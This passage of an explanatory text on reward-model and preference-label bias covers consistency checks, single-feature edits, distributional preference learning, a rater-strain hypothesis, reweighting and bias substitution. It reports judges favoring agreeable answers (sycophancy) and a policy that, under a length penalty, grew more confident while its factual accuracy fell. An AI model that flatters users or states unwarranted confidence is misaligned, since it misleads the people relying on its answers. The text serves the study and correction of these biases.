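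Interactions also take a lot of data to estimate precisely. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) fits a model in which the advantage of playing white in chess can grow with the two players' average strength. Across 24,888 tournament games, white won an estimated 54.5% of decisive games between average players and 55.4% between players 2 log-odds stronger. Including the interaction improved the fit, but the 95% interval for the interaction ran from 0.000 to 0.074.

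### Comparing direct and chained odds

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a direct comparison equal the sum of the log-odds along any chain that links the same two answers. The size and direction of a discrepancy give clues about its cause:

| Judge | Sum of four steps | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature (4/3), steps of 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Order bias of ln 3, steps of 1 | 3.07 | 3.51 |
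| Position alone in 25% of trials, steps of 1 | 2.89 | 1.83 |
| Fixed bonus of 0.5 for the longer answer, steps of 100 words | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Bonus of 0.0025 per word, steps of 100 words | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the first and last rows show, this check misses a uniform temperature and any bonus that belongs to each answer.

For menus, developers can compare the odds that judges choose one answer over another when they see only those two and when they also see a third. If the third answer raises the odds of the one it resembles, it is acting as a decoy, and if it lowers them, it is splitting the vote.

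A single loop of comparisons is rarely informative. To detect the 0.44 difference in the second row at twice its standard error, developers would need about 1,100 labels for each of the five pairs, so they have to pool many loops. Bakshi and colleagues did this by grouping models into families. On held-out votes, plain scores left the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and a correction with four to six parameters roughly halved that error. The correction also predicted the votes better, though mostly because it modeled ties. When they applied it unchanged to newly released models, any improvement in the odds was too small for their test to detect.

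### Editing one feature at a time

Detecting features that the score absorbs requires an experiment. Developers change one feature of an answer, keep the rest as similar as possible, and measure how the judgments change. *RATE* (2024) applies this idea to reward models. Comparing the average reward of answers with and without a feature measures only a correlation, because the two groups may differ in many other ways. The causal effect is the change in reward when only that feature changes. Adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from answers that have it, so both need testing.

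Language models usually do the editing, and they rarely change only one thing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses such rewrites as training data and calls them approximations because exact counterfactual texts are intractable to produce. Comparing two rewrites with each other, instead of a rewrite with its original, at least keeps any traces that rewriting leaves on both from affecting the comparison.

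It is better to compare the two versions with the same varied set of other answers than with each other. If judges see them side by side, the edited feature may be the only visible difference, and they may give it more weight than usual. Using varied opponents also distinguishes the two kinds of length preference. Suppose developers pad a 280-word answer to 320 words without adding information. If a judge adds 0.0025 per word, the padding raises the answer's margin by 0.1 against every opponent. If a judge instead adds 0.5 to whichever answer is longer, the padding raises the margin by 1.0 against a 300-word opponent and changes nothing against opponents of 100 or 500 words.

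An edited pair shows that a feature causes judges to prefer an answer, but it doesn't show whether that preference is a mistake. Extra words, for example, may be useful. When the feature is agreement with the user, developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by editing the prompt and keeping both answers the same. If judges add 0.5 to the score of whichever answer agrees, reversing the user's stated belief moves the log-odds by 1.0, although the facts haven't changed. Some of that change could still be legitimate, since a user with a false belief may need an answer that addresses it.

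### Looking for hidden context without knowing what it is

The checks so far require a suspect. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, does not. The model gives each answer a distribution of scores, in one version a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and predicts that i beats j with probability

Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/√(s_i² + s_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If judges are inconsistent about an answer, the fit can widen its distribution. The share of variation that the answers themselves explain is

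r² = variance of μ across answers / (variance of μ + average s²).

In a synthetic test where a hidden coin flip affected the value of only some options, the model gave those options wide distributions. On Anthropic's dataset of conversations, r² was 0.89 when the labels concerned only helpfulness and 0.77 when they concerned only harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets without telling the model which criterion applied. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three cases.

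You can't tell from a low r² whether the hidden context is noise or a shift. A low r² can also result from the choice of answers rather than from the judges. If the average s² is 1, r² is 0.8 when the variance in answer quality is 4 and 0.5 when it is 1.

A consistent bias can raise r². Suppose judges add a length bonus that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 1. The bonus becomes part of μ, so r² in the second case rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the biased labels look less noisy. The method is therefore better at finding preferences that vary than preferences that are consistently wrong.

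### Auditing for changes in the judges

Judges may also change over time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, without data, that people who label distressing material under pressure may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that this strain changes preference labels.

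Raters' states would add only noise if they varied independently around a stable preference, but strain would shift the learned reward if it were common and favored the same kind of answer. For example, if strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by 15 percentage points, a 50% win rate becomes 53%, and the fitted reward gap grows by 0.12.

Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors, which makes the shift harder to detect. In the authors' illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. If each rater gives one label, together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, which is too large to reliably detect a 3-point shift.

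The proposed audit uses records that companies may already have. Timestamps show how long a rater has been working, and recent prompts show how much sensitive material the rater has seen. The hypothesis predicts that preferences drift with this exposure. It loses support if preferences remain stable after researchers account for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Testing agreement with held-out labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because those labels would contain the same shift. The proposal also includes measuring emotional validation in the answers of finished models, but this could have many other causes.

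### Correcting the fit

Developers can include a feature that is not part of the answer, such as the order in which answers were shown, when they fit the reward model and leave it out when they score answers. Length is harder to remove this way because the reward model can infer it from the text, so the score can still include some or all of its effect.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for length in two ways. It subtracts a multiple of the length difference from the score gap, fits the result to the labels, and then uses that same result as the corrected gap. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the subtraction would cancel out, so any benefit of this penalty must come from the limits of real training. The paper also draws a more balanced mix of pairs in which the longer or the shorter answer won, but this removes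 some of the quality that made longer answers win. The method selected worse training data when both corrections were removed, and also when the penalty was zero or too large.

Another option is to change the weight of each pair. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in short, detailed and formatted versions and so works like a set of edited pairs. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on each part of the benchmark, a quantity they call susceptibility. They used these estimates to calculate new weights, then trained the model again. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they reversed the labels of those pairs.

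| RM-Bench accuracy | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model gained about as much where style was misleading as it lost where style helped, and changed little where style was equal. Removing a style bonus should produce this pattern, so it doesn't suggest that the model became better at recognizing correct answers. The benchmark also supplied the target for the weights, so it isn't an independent test. On RewardBench 2, which the researchers also consulted when choosing settings, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

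The weights were only weakly related to length, with a correlation of −0.23, and weights based on length alone did much worse. The new weights also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which judges had rejected a short refusal, and confirmed it by experiment. The longer answer deserved to win in those pairs, so a general correction against length was wrong for them. Setting a separate target for each subject area gained 10.2 points where style misled, instead of 14.2, and raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3.

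### When one correction creates another bias

A correction can also move the problem to a feature that nobody is measuring. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both at their starting levels.

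The covariance formula from the discussion of optimization suggests why. For small β, subtracting λ times length from the reward changes the average of any other feature g by approximately

−βλ × Cov(g, length).

If longer answers tend to express more doubt, confidence and length covary negatively, and a length penalty makes answers more confident. The researchers note that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words. The penalty could also change other features that covary with length. In 14,375 responses to posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore favor endorsement, although the penalty in the training experiment caused no significant change in sycophancy.

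Standard tests of a reward model can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But this correlation pooled answers to different prompts, while best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt. After the adjustment, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On grade-school math problems, all five then tended to score longer answers higher.

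They also prove that the gap is unavoidable for tests on a fixed set of answers. They construct four cases with the same test answers, true rewards, reward model and correction, but different base policies. Every score computed from the test set is therefore the same in all four cases. But after optimization, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and removes too much in the fourth. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out the last three outcomes.

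One recommended check is to optimize against the corrected reward, using best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, from at least two different base policies. Developers should then measure quality along with length, confidence or sycophancy, whichever the correction targeted. They should also report how the correction changed the reward scale, because this affects the effective optimization strength. A clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.
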